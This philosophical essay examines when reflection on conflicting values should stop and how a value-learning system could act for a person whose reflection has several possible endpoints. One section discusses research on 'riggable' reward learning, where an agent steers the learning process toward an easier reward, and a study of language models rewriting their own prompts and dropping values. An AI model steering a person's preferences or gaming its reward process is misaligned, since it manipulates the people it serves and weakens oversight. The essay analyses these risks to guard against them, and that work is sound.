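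In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt replaced decision with satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, which means only that she has no tendency to change her condition. She does not have to approve of the condition or believe it is good, so there is no act for a higher-order desire to endorse. This ends the regress, but it closely resembles the test that Armstrong criticised and has the same weakness, since depression, boredom and resignation can also remove the urge to change. Peeters, drawing partly on work by David Velleman, objects that someone satisfied in this way may be hard to distinguish from a wanton. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes the related point that the search for a consistent morality also ends if one loses the wish to have one.

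Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the absence of any wish to change be reflective. An official who understands her situation and is content differs from one worn out by four months of hearings. But to tell them apart, someone has to assess how each came to feel as she does. Peeters doubts that Frankfurt can explain this assessment without bringing back the higher-order attitudes he had hoped to avoid.

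Scanlon observes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt shifted his emphasis from whether a person's desires are her own to an ideal of psychic health. Satisfaction is more convincing as part of such an ideal, since a person can be at peace with values she has good reason to question. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later reappraisal, partly defends Frankfurt, arguing that critics who ask him for normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. Even if he succeeded, he would not have shown that the endpoint of reflection has authority.

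Watson avoids the hierarchy by starting from what people think is worth doing. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win because he judges that abstaining is better. If so, there is no series of levels to cut short. But Watson accepts that a person's standpoint may be incomplete and contain conflicts she cannot resolve, which is the official's difficulty. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he later acknowledged that someone can freely do something because it is fun or thrilling, even if she does not value it as best. A person's considered judgments therefore do not always represent her better than her enthusiasms do.

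### Self-endorsement and the regress of checks

Asking which procedure a wiser version of a person would choose does not by itself settle how to resolve her conflicting attitudes, because the answer depends on how that version became wiser. One way to avoid an endless series of such questions is to look for a procedure that she would approve of after going through it. This test, self-endorsement, is too easy to pass. The amplifying rule moves the official towards whichever value is already ahead, so she ends up caring only about culture or only about freedom. In either state she can say that the rule helped her to see what mattered. Brainwashing would also pass if the victim were taught to be grateful for it.

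Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the official concludes that someone bullied her into her view, she has a reason to start again. The self-endorsement test can therefore rule out some procedures, but it cannot show which of the rest to use.

One could also ask for approval from other end states. Suppose the official might reflect by reading, by debating with friends or by living in the minority community for a year. After reading or debating, she would approve of both of those methods but not of living in the community. After living there, she would approve only of that method and think the other two superficial. Reading and debating then have two approvals each, and living in the community has one. But if someone adds two more ways of living in the community, and each of the three leads her to approve of all three, they have three approvals each. The result depends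 on who drew up the list of methods and how finely they divided it.

She could also try to make a single procedure safer by checking each step. For example, her conclusion might stand only if ten copies of her, with a hundred years to think, would approve every step of her reasoning. It is hard to say why there should be ten copies and not a thousand, or why nobody should check the copies, since another panel could always review the last one's work.

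If the panels were looking for factual errors, this would hardly matter. If each panel caught half of the errors that the previous ones had missed, fewer than one in a thousand would be left after ten panels, and she could stop with a fair idea of the risk. But according to the view under discussion, what she values is whatever her idealised self would want, so the panels' approval makes an answer correct, and there is no earlier answer for them to approach. If an eleventh panel would have disagreed, she cannot treat this as a small remaining error, because nothing makes the tenth panel's verdict the standard instead of the eleventh's.

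An endless series of checks may still have a limit. Lipman proved that a complete list of ways of thinking can exist, and averaging can settle the kind of regress Trammell studied. Both results need conditions that a person's meta-preferences may violate. Even if the checks have a limit, a different kind of check might have led to a different limit.

### Replies that do without a final check

If every reasonable procedure led to the same verdict, the official would not have to choose between them. This is a good reply where the procedures do agree, as they probably do on many verdicts. It is hard to imagine any careful reflection making her want as many languages as possible to die out. There is less reason to expect agreement on the school law. Simulated agents can reach several equilibria from one starting point, and in the experiments with Cornell students, revision made people's answers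 only slightly more alike from one session to the next.

Someone must also decide which procedures count as reasonable. Leaving out hypnosis and bribery is a value judgment, but hardly anyone would dispute it. More seriously, agreement between procedures would not oblige a person to accept the result. If a gentle man learned that every form of reflection he trusted would eventually make him cruel, he could take this as a warning and refuse to follow any of them that far.

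Another reply is to tolerate vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man has to lose to be bald, yet some men are bald. Similarly, if reflection leaves the official's weight on freedom anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65, she still opposes the law. Tolerance is reasonable if the possible end states are close together, or if they all support the same decision. But rules C and P leave her caring only about tradition when applied in one order and only about freedom when applied in the other. Tolerance does not help there, because neither outcome is a borderline case of the other.

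Paul Christiano has suggested a more practical approach, in which a person improves herself in small steps and each version of her approves the next. The official could begin with changes that few people would dispute, such as getting some sleep, settling urgent threats and reading the report on school enrolment. She could then trust her improved self to choose the next change better than she would now. Christiano offers this approach as a useful way to look for answers, but agrees that it does not work as a definition of what is good.

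Someone can approve every step of a change without approving the change as a whole. Suppose the official always accepts a shift of 0.02 in her weights but would never accept a shift of 0.3 at once. Thirty small steps could take her weight on freedom from 0.8 to 0.2, a change she would have refused at the start. She could require her original self to approve the whole change, but that would rule out any conclusion her original self would resist, even an improvement.

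Christiano recognises that the early steps are not neutral either. People have conflicting desires, and different ways of improving a person may shift the balance between them. A few nights of good sleep might calm the anger that made the official take up the teenagers' cause. The obvious improvements also run out fairly soon. The official then has to ask which further kinds of reflection are best, and eventually faces the same question about culture and freedom that she began with.

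According to the last reply, reflection does end in a decision, but this is not a fault. Suppose the official knows all the relevant facts and believes that she should do whatever she would do if she knew them. She already knows them, so her rule amounts to doing whatever she does. She can make progress only by deciding, without trying to match what some better version of herself would decide. Frankfurt had a similar idea in "Identification and Wholeheartedness", where he wrote (as quoted by Peeters) that a person who makes such a decision "constitutes himself".

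The official cares a great deal about the choice and has reasons on each side, but those reasons do not determine the answer. Her choice is still not arbitrary in the way that picking one of two identical tins of soup is, because a shopper does not care which tin she gets. By choosing, the official makes one set of reasons central to her life, and she can then be consistent or inconsistent with that choice, defend it, and regret it.

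This is the most convincing of the replies, but people often want reflection to show them what they already valued. If the official partly created her values by choosing, she cannot cite her equilibrium as evidence that she had held them all along. She also cannot use her decision to dismiss objections she has not answered, since, as Piper argued, being decisive does not remove a question. The reply also applies only to values she settles herself, because a choice that someone else makes for her, or that a programmer builds into a procedure, is not an act of self-creation.

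### Why reflection stops, and when it matters

How suspicious we should be of a stop depends on the reason for it. If the official stops because another round would change nothing, she is making a claim about her preferences and her revision procedure that could be false, and in that sense calling the result an equilibrium is a finding. But the result also depends on her earlier decision to adopt that procedure. The only stable weight on freedom is 0.6 under the averaging rule and 0.5 under the swapping rule, and she can't work out which rule to use from the fact that she has reached a fixed point.

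She might instead stop because more reflection would take too much time or computation. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* imagines a universe that allows 10²⁰ years of computation. Near the end of that time, it would make sense to stop refining one's morality and use what is left to fulfill it. If the universe then turned out to last another 10⁵⁰ years, refining one's morality would be worthwhile again. She can stop for this reason honestly, because she doesn't have to claim that her answer is final, and her rule for stopping specifies what would reopen the question.

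The value of further reflection is harder to estimate. Suppose the official would lose 1 unit of value by thinking for another month, with a one in ten chance of becoming convinced that she has been wrong about the law. By her new standards, that correction would be worth 20 units. If she trusts those standards, the expected gain of 2 units outweighs the loss, and she should continue. By her present standards, changing her mind would itself be a loss, so she should stop now. She cannot work out whether to keep reflecting until she has decided how far to trust the standards she might come to hold.

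She may also stop because a rule requires it, as when the council votes on 1 June or a program returns whatever it has after ten rounds. Neither limit reflects what she values, so this kind of stopping comes closest to what the fiat argument describes. It may still be harmless. Under the averaging rule, an official who starts with no weight on freedom can tell from the error bound after four rounds that she will oppose the law, so a limit of forty rounds would give the same verdict as a limit of ten.

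Under the swapping rule, an official who starts by favouring culture supports the law after any even number of rounds and opposes it after any odd number, so she would support it with a limit of ten but oppose it with a limit of eleven. Whoever sets the limit therefore chooses her verdict, perhaps without realising it. If he sets it before anyone knows which verdict it will produce, he cannot use it to get the one he wants, but the limit still determines the result.

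She can often detect this by moving the stopping point a few rounds in either direction and seeing whether her decision changes. This check takes little effort and would expose the swapping rule at once, but it would miss slow drift through ever smaller revisions. It would also miss a value she had dropped early, since every later round would leave it out.

How much it matters if she stops reflecting at the wrong time also depends on what she does next. If the council passes a law that lapses after five years unless members renew it, she can vote now and reconsider later. That is easier on her than a permanent law, but the choice is still not fully reversible. A language that loses its last young speakers during those five years will probably not recover, and a pupil cannot regain the years she spent in a school she would not have chosen.

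## Acting for a person whose reflection could end in several places

A value-learning system may have to act for someone before she has finished reflecting. Suppose the official asks such a system to draft her proposal for the council. The system models how she would think after reading, debating and spending time in the minority community, in many different orders that she would accept as fair. In some orders she ends up caring mostly about culture, in others mostly about freedom, and in the rest about both equally. Each end state is stable, so the system cannot choose between them by looking for a fixed point.

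### Spread, muddle and distance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should do, allowed for the possibility that a person's reflection could end in several places. The AI would carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky calls what a person would want under such conditions that person's volition. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B. The AI needs to correct only one of Fred's beliefs to work this out. Fred would have to change far more before he could say how to program an AI, because he has never heard of one, and Yudkowsky expected that different possible versions of Fred would write different programs.

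Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how well a volition can guide action. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want the banana once she had it but would complain if she didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. The official's volition has a lot of spread, even if each of her possible end states is free of muddle and easy to explain to her.

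Where spread is high, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open, wait for people to decide, and be slower to promote things than to prevent them. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thought this would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. If a volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

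This caution is sensible, but it does not help the official much, because each side can present its choice as the one that prevents harm. Passing the school law prevents the loss of a language, and rejecting it prevents the coercion of teenagers.

Yudkowsky also considered what to do if different acceptable definitions of volition led to different results, each best by its own standard. The AI could look for one that clearly stood out, but if none did, he was content with any that gave people a nice place to live. He thought the programmers might try up to three versions if the first went badly, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the information needed to pick one of three possibilities. If each version led the official to a different end state, the programmers could choose which values she ended up with.

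Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, has the AI act to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. A commenter on *CEV*, a discussion of the tension between coherence and extrapolation, suggests making people's wishes coherent before extrapolating them. The order can matter for one person too. Suppose the official gives freedom a weight of 0.3 in one mood and 0.6 in another. If the system averages the moods first, it gets 0.45, which the amplifying rule takes to 0. If it applies the rule to each mood first, it gets 0 and 1, whose average is 0.5.

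### Four policies and three end states

Suppose the official can propose one of four policies. Policy A is compulsory schooling in the minority language, and B leaves everything to the families. C is a well-funded bilingual school that pupils may leave, and D is a small annual prize for writing in the language. The table gives each policy's value for culture and for freedom, and its total score in each end state. For example, if an end state gives culture 80 per cent of the weight and freedom 20 per cent, A's score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8.

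| Policy | Culture, freedom | 80/20 | 50/50 | 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 0, 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system that acts only where the end states agree can reject D in favour of C, but it cannot choose between A, B and C, because each comes first in one end state. C is better than D for both culture and freedom, so any weights would give the same answer. Agreement is more fragile when the rejected policy is better on one of the two. For example, C ranks above a policy worth 8 for culture and 1 for freedom in all three end states. If the system finds one more route, which leads to weights of 95/5, the new policy scores 7.65 there against 7 for C, and the end states no longer agree.

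Averaging always gives an answer. If the three end states count equally, A and B average 5, C averages 7 and D averages 1, so the system proposes C. If the first end state counts for 90 per cent and the others for 5 per cent each, A averages 7.55 and the system proposes A instead. When the other two end states share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than C once the first end state's weight passes about 78 per cent.

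The system therefore needs a defensible way to weight the routes. It could use the chance that the official would take each route if left alone, but then her values would depend partly on accidents, such as which memoir the local library stocks. Equal weights would depend on how finely someone had divided the routes, as the earlier count of approvals did. The system could also use her own ratings of the routes, but these may differ between end states.

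Averaging also assumes that a point means the same in every end state. Multiplying all the scores in the 80/20 column by ten would leave that end state's ranking unchanged, but with equal shares A would then average 29 and C 28, putting A ahead. Someone might defend the larger numbers by saying the official cares more intensely in that state, but we cannot tell from the rankings alone whether she does.

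A more cautious system could choose the policy that minimises its largest possible loss from being wrong about where she would end up. Here that policy is C, which is never more than 1 point below the best policy, while A and B can each be 6 points below it. The system can apply this rule without assigning shares to the routes, though it must still compare points across end states. If C were worth only 4 points for each value, A and B would have higher averages with equal shares, at 5 points each. A system using the cautious rule would still choose C, because its largest possible loss would be 4 points rather than 6. The system would then have to know how cautious the official wants it to be.

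The system could instead stay close to her present preferences. If she now weights culture and freedom at 60/40, A scores 6 and C scores 7, so the system can propose C without predicting where reflection would take her. Armstrong's 2019 agenda limits extrapolation in a similar way. Yudkowsky thought that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere in one another's lives.

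Staying close to the official's present weights is easy to defend when she is happy with them. But suppose she gives 75% of the weight to culture and 25% to freedom, and says that nostalgia accounts for 10 points of the culture weight and should not count. At her present weights, the system would propose A, which scores 7.5. If it moves those 10 points to freedom, her weights become 65/35, A's score drops to 6.5 and the system proposes C. The system has to decide whether moving the points is a small correction she has asked for or the first step of the reflection it was supposed to avoid.

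It could also keep her options open. Suppose it proposes D for one year, and by then she has reached one of the three end states, each equally likely. She would then choose a policy that scores 8, 7 or 8, for an average of about 7.67. Waiting is therefore better than adopting C now unless the delay lowers the score by more than about 0.67 points. All three end states rank D last as a permanent policy, but a system that ruled it out for that reason would lose a useful temporary measure. However, the loss from waiting may be large if the last young speakers are growing up during that year.

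Finally, the official could choose her own route. She might decide to live in the minority community before debating the law, knowing that this will probably make her care more about culture. The result would then be partly her own work, which gives it an authority that a system's choice would not have. This is the best response when there is time. However, she needs to know roughly where each route leads, and telling her this may change where they lead. The system may also have written the list of routes she chooses from.

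### Steering by choosing the questions

A system can influence which end state someone reaches without lying. When a learning process sets the goal by which a system measures its success, the system can score higher by steering that process. In the example above, the best available policy scores 8 in either lopsided end state but only 7 in the balanced one. A system that tries to maximise the official's eventual score would therefore gain by steering her away from the balanced end state.

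*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. A banker's goals are easy to satisfy and bring a reward of 10, while a doctor's bring only 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career, so an agent that maximizes reward would ask the mother.

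Armstrong and his co-authors call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn. A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the agent's score by 1 point under either career. The agent still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker and would score only 1 as a doctor. But asking her leaves it worse off by both a banker's standard and a doctor's. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to take a guaranteed loss of this kind.

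An agent that cannot shift the average result can still gain by manipulating the process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. A reward for a white win and a reward for a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because it is easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one. The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent can only learn what they are.

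Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid, where one square held money worth 10 to a banker and another held a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it took the money and calculated its reward as 4.9. Asking either parent would have taught it the doctor's standard, by which it scored −0.1.

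In another version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the mother's answer was defined as correct. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It credited itself with 5.2 on average but actually earned 2.45, while an agent that treated only the mother's answer as correct earned 5.0.

That second agent used a counterfactual rule, under which the right reward function is the one that would have resulted from a fixed default course of action. For example, a designer could tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but that doesn't change what the person would have written.

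The rule could be that the system serves whatever values the official would have reached without it. This removes the incentive to steer her, but it does not make her unassisted route the right one. The designer still has to choose the default, just as the experimenters had to choose the mother. A coin toss between the two memoirs would also put the result beyond the system's control, but it would not show what she values.

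Protection against steering also conflicts with keeping options open. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, even what counts as asking. But someone who doesn't know where her reflection should end has good reason to want to correct the process later. She has to either accept some risk that the system will influence her corrections or give up some of her freedom to make them.

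In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, because people form preferences through interaction and even a question can change what someone wants. They would judge a system partly by the changes it causes over time. One of their tests, reflective endorsement, is whether the person's final preferences lead her to support the whole course of events. They acknowledge that the answer depends on when someone asks her.

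This test is a form of self-endorsement and is just as easy to pass, since a system that had steered the official would also have shaped the values she looked back with. Kanwal and Tran also require limits on manipulation and a sound basis in knowledge, and when several end states are possible, the assessment has to rest mostly on those requirements.

### Language models that revise their own principles

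A designer might have a language model simulate the official's reflection, or let the model reflect on its own principles. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested how six models released in 2024 and 2025 behave when they can rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In every round it drafted a new version, tried it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft or declared that it had converged. The usual limit was 20 rounds.

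In each run, Stroganov told the model to do whatever it liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54. The table shows how many of the three runs ended with a declaration of convergence.

| Model | No set goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
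| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In all, 31 runs ended with the model declaring convergence, but that declaration is a decision to stop and does not show that the model had reached a fixed point. Stroganov did not restart the finished runs to see whether the models would change their prompts again. The stopping point depended mainly on the model, though the instruction also mattered a great deal for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. If a designer used such models to simulate a person's reflection, the choice of model could therefore influence when the reflection stopped, without the designer intending it.

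Some runs that did not stop resemble the cycles described earlier. In one, Gemini gave itself a series of identities, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, and returned to each several times. Under each new identity, it criticised the one before. GPT-4o continued for 101 rounds in one extended run. When it was instructed to become better, about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each prompt were typically new, but its behaviour seems to have changed much less.

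Stroganov checked this by generating answers under the old and new prompts and having the same model choose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each. A choice counted only if the model repeated it with the answers in the opposite order. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons. Its behavior may therefore have settled while its self-description kept changing. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer prompt's in 3.

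Values could also disappear from the prompts. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after using it in an earlier prompt. One Claude Sonnet run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt no longer mentions helpfulness or uncertainty, although the model may still have acted on both.

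Runs of the same model ended with more similar value words than runs of different models. The average overlap was 0.59 within models and 0.48 between them, where 1 means identical sets of words. Although all the runs began with an empty prompt, the same model did not always reach the same list of values. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, but they already appeared in the first prompts, so this agreement probably comes more from training than from reflection. The study is exploratory, with three runs per instruction, and it mainly measures what models write about their values.

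Other studies find convergence in performance, which is easier to measure. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different statements of values. When they could revise these in every round, the differences between their scores on a programming benchmark shrank about threefold, but agents with similar scores can still have different values. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models' performance levels off when they correct their answers over several rounds. They attribute this to the instruction to self-correct, repeated in every round, which activates moral concepts that make the model less uncertain. The result may therefore be stable partly because of that instruction.

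None of these studies gives a model the same revisions in different orders. The closest evidence is about the order of questions. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) reports tests in which models chose between moral principles in a series of conflicts. In 26 of 30 sets, reversing the order of the conflicts changed either the ranking or whether the choices formed a consistent ranking.

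Training can reduce one kind of instability while increasing another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing two options changed a model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of pairs before it trained on moral arguments using its own rewards, and in 6.6 per cent afterwards. But the rate at which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found that in 37.9 per cent of dilemmas the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes in wording but changed with the story's point of view. A simulation could therefore pass a test for order effects and still give verdicts that depend on who tells the story.

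The test proposed earlier for people reading two memoirs would be easier to run on models, because an experimenter can restart a model from the same prompt. She would have to run each order many times, since a model's answers also vary by chance.

Some researchers want developers to use reflective equilibrium to train or guide models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes the wide form of the method and holds that any equilibrium must remain open to revision. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links the method to gains in accuracy and truthfulness. Those gains give less support for using it to weigh the official's two values, because that question may have no correct answer.

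### Whether meta-preferences settle the matter

A person's meta-preferences can sometimes settle what a system should do. Suppose the official says that she never wants to give either culture or freedom a weight below 30 per cent. This rules out the 80/20 and 20/80 end states and leaves only the balanced one, in which she favours C. If she would say the same whichever route her reflection took, the system has a strong reason to propose C.

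But suppose she says that she wants to be wholehearted and would hate to spend her life torn between two values. That wish rules out the balanced end state and leaves the two that disagree most. Yudkowsky noticed that wanting to be a better person can either reduce or increase spread. A man who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if he is unsure what kind of person he wants to be, that doubt may affect hundreds of other decisions.

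The official could also have a meta-preference about what to do when her end states conflict. Before she reflects, she might choose C as insurance, since she gives up at most 1 point and avoids a possible loss of 6. Once she reaches the 80/20 state, she no longer needs the insurance and would rather have A. Her present and future selves therefore disagree about which rule the system should follow, and she may have no further view about which of them should decide.

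Meta-preferences therefore often narrow the range of acceptable answers, but only occasionally to one. The system still has to identify her meta-preferences, which it cannot do from her behaviour alone, and decide how much weight to give each one and whether to consult her before or after she reflects. It also needs a rule for acting when the remaining end states disagree. She may have views on all of this, but the system would need a procedure for using those views too.

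This leaves the choice of procedure undetermined instead. That can still be an improvement, because the official can examine a procedure before she knows which policy it favours, compare how it handles other cases, and reject it if it loses something she cares about. She can also act before settling every question about her values. Every procedure considered here ranks C above D as a permanent policy, so she can reject D without deciding which procedure is best.

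The choice of procedure can nevertheless decide the outcome without anyone noticing. A designer who raised the share of the 80/20 end state from 75 to 80 per cent might not realise that this would make schooling in the minority language compulsory. The system should tell the official that its proposal depends on that share and let her choose between A and C.
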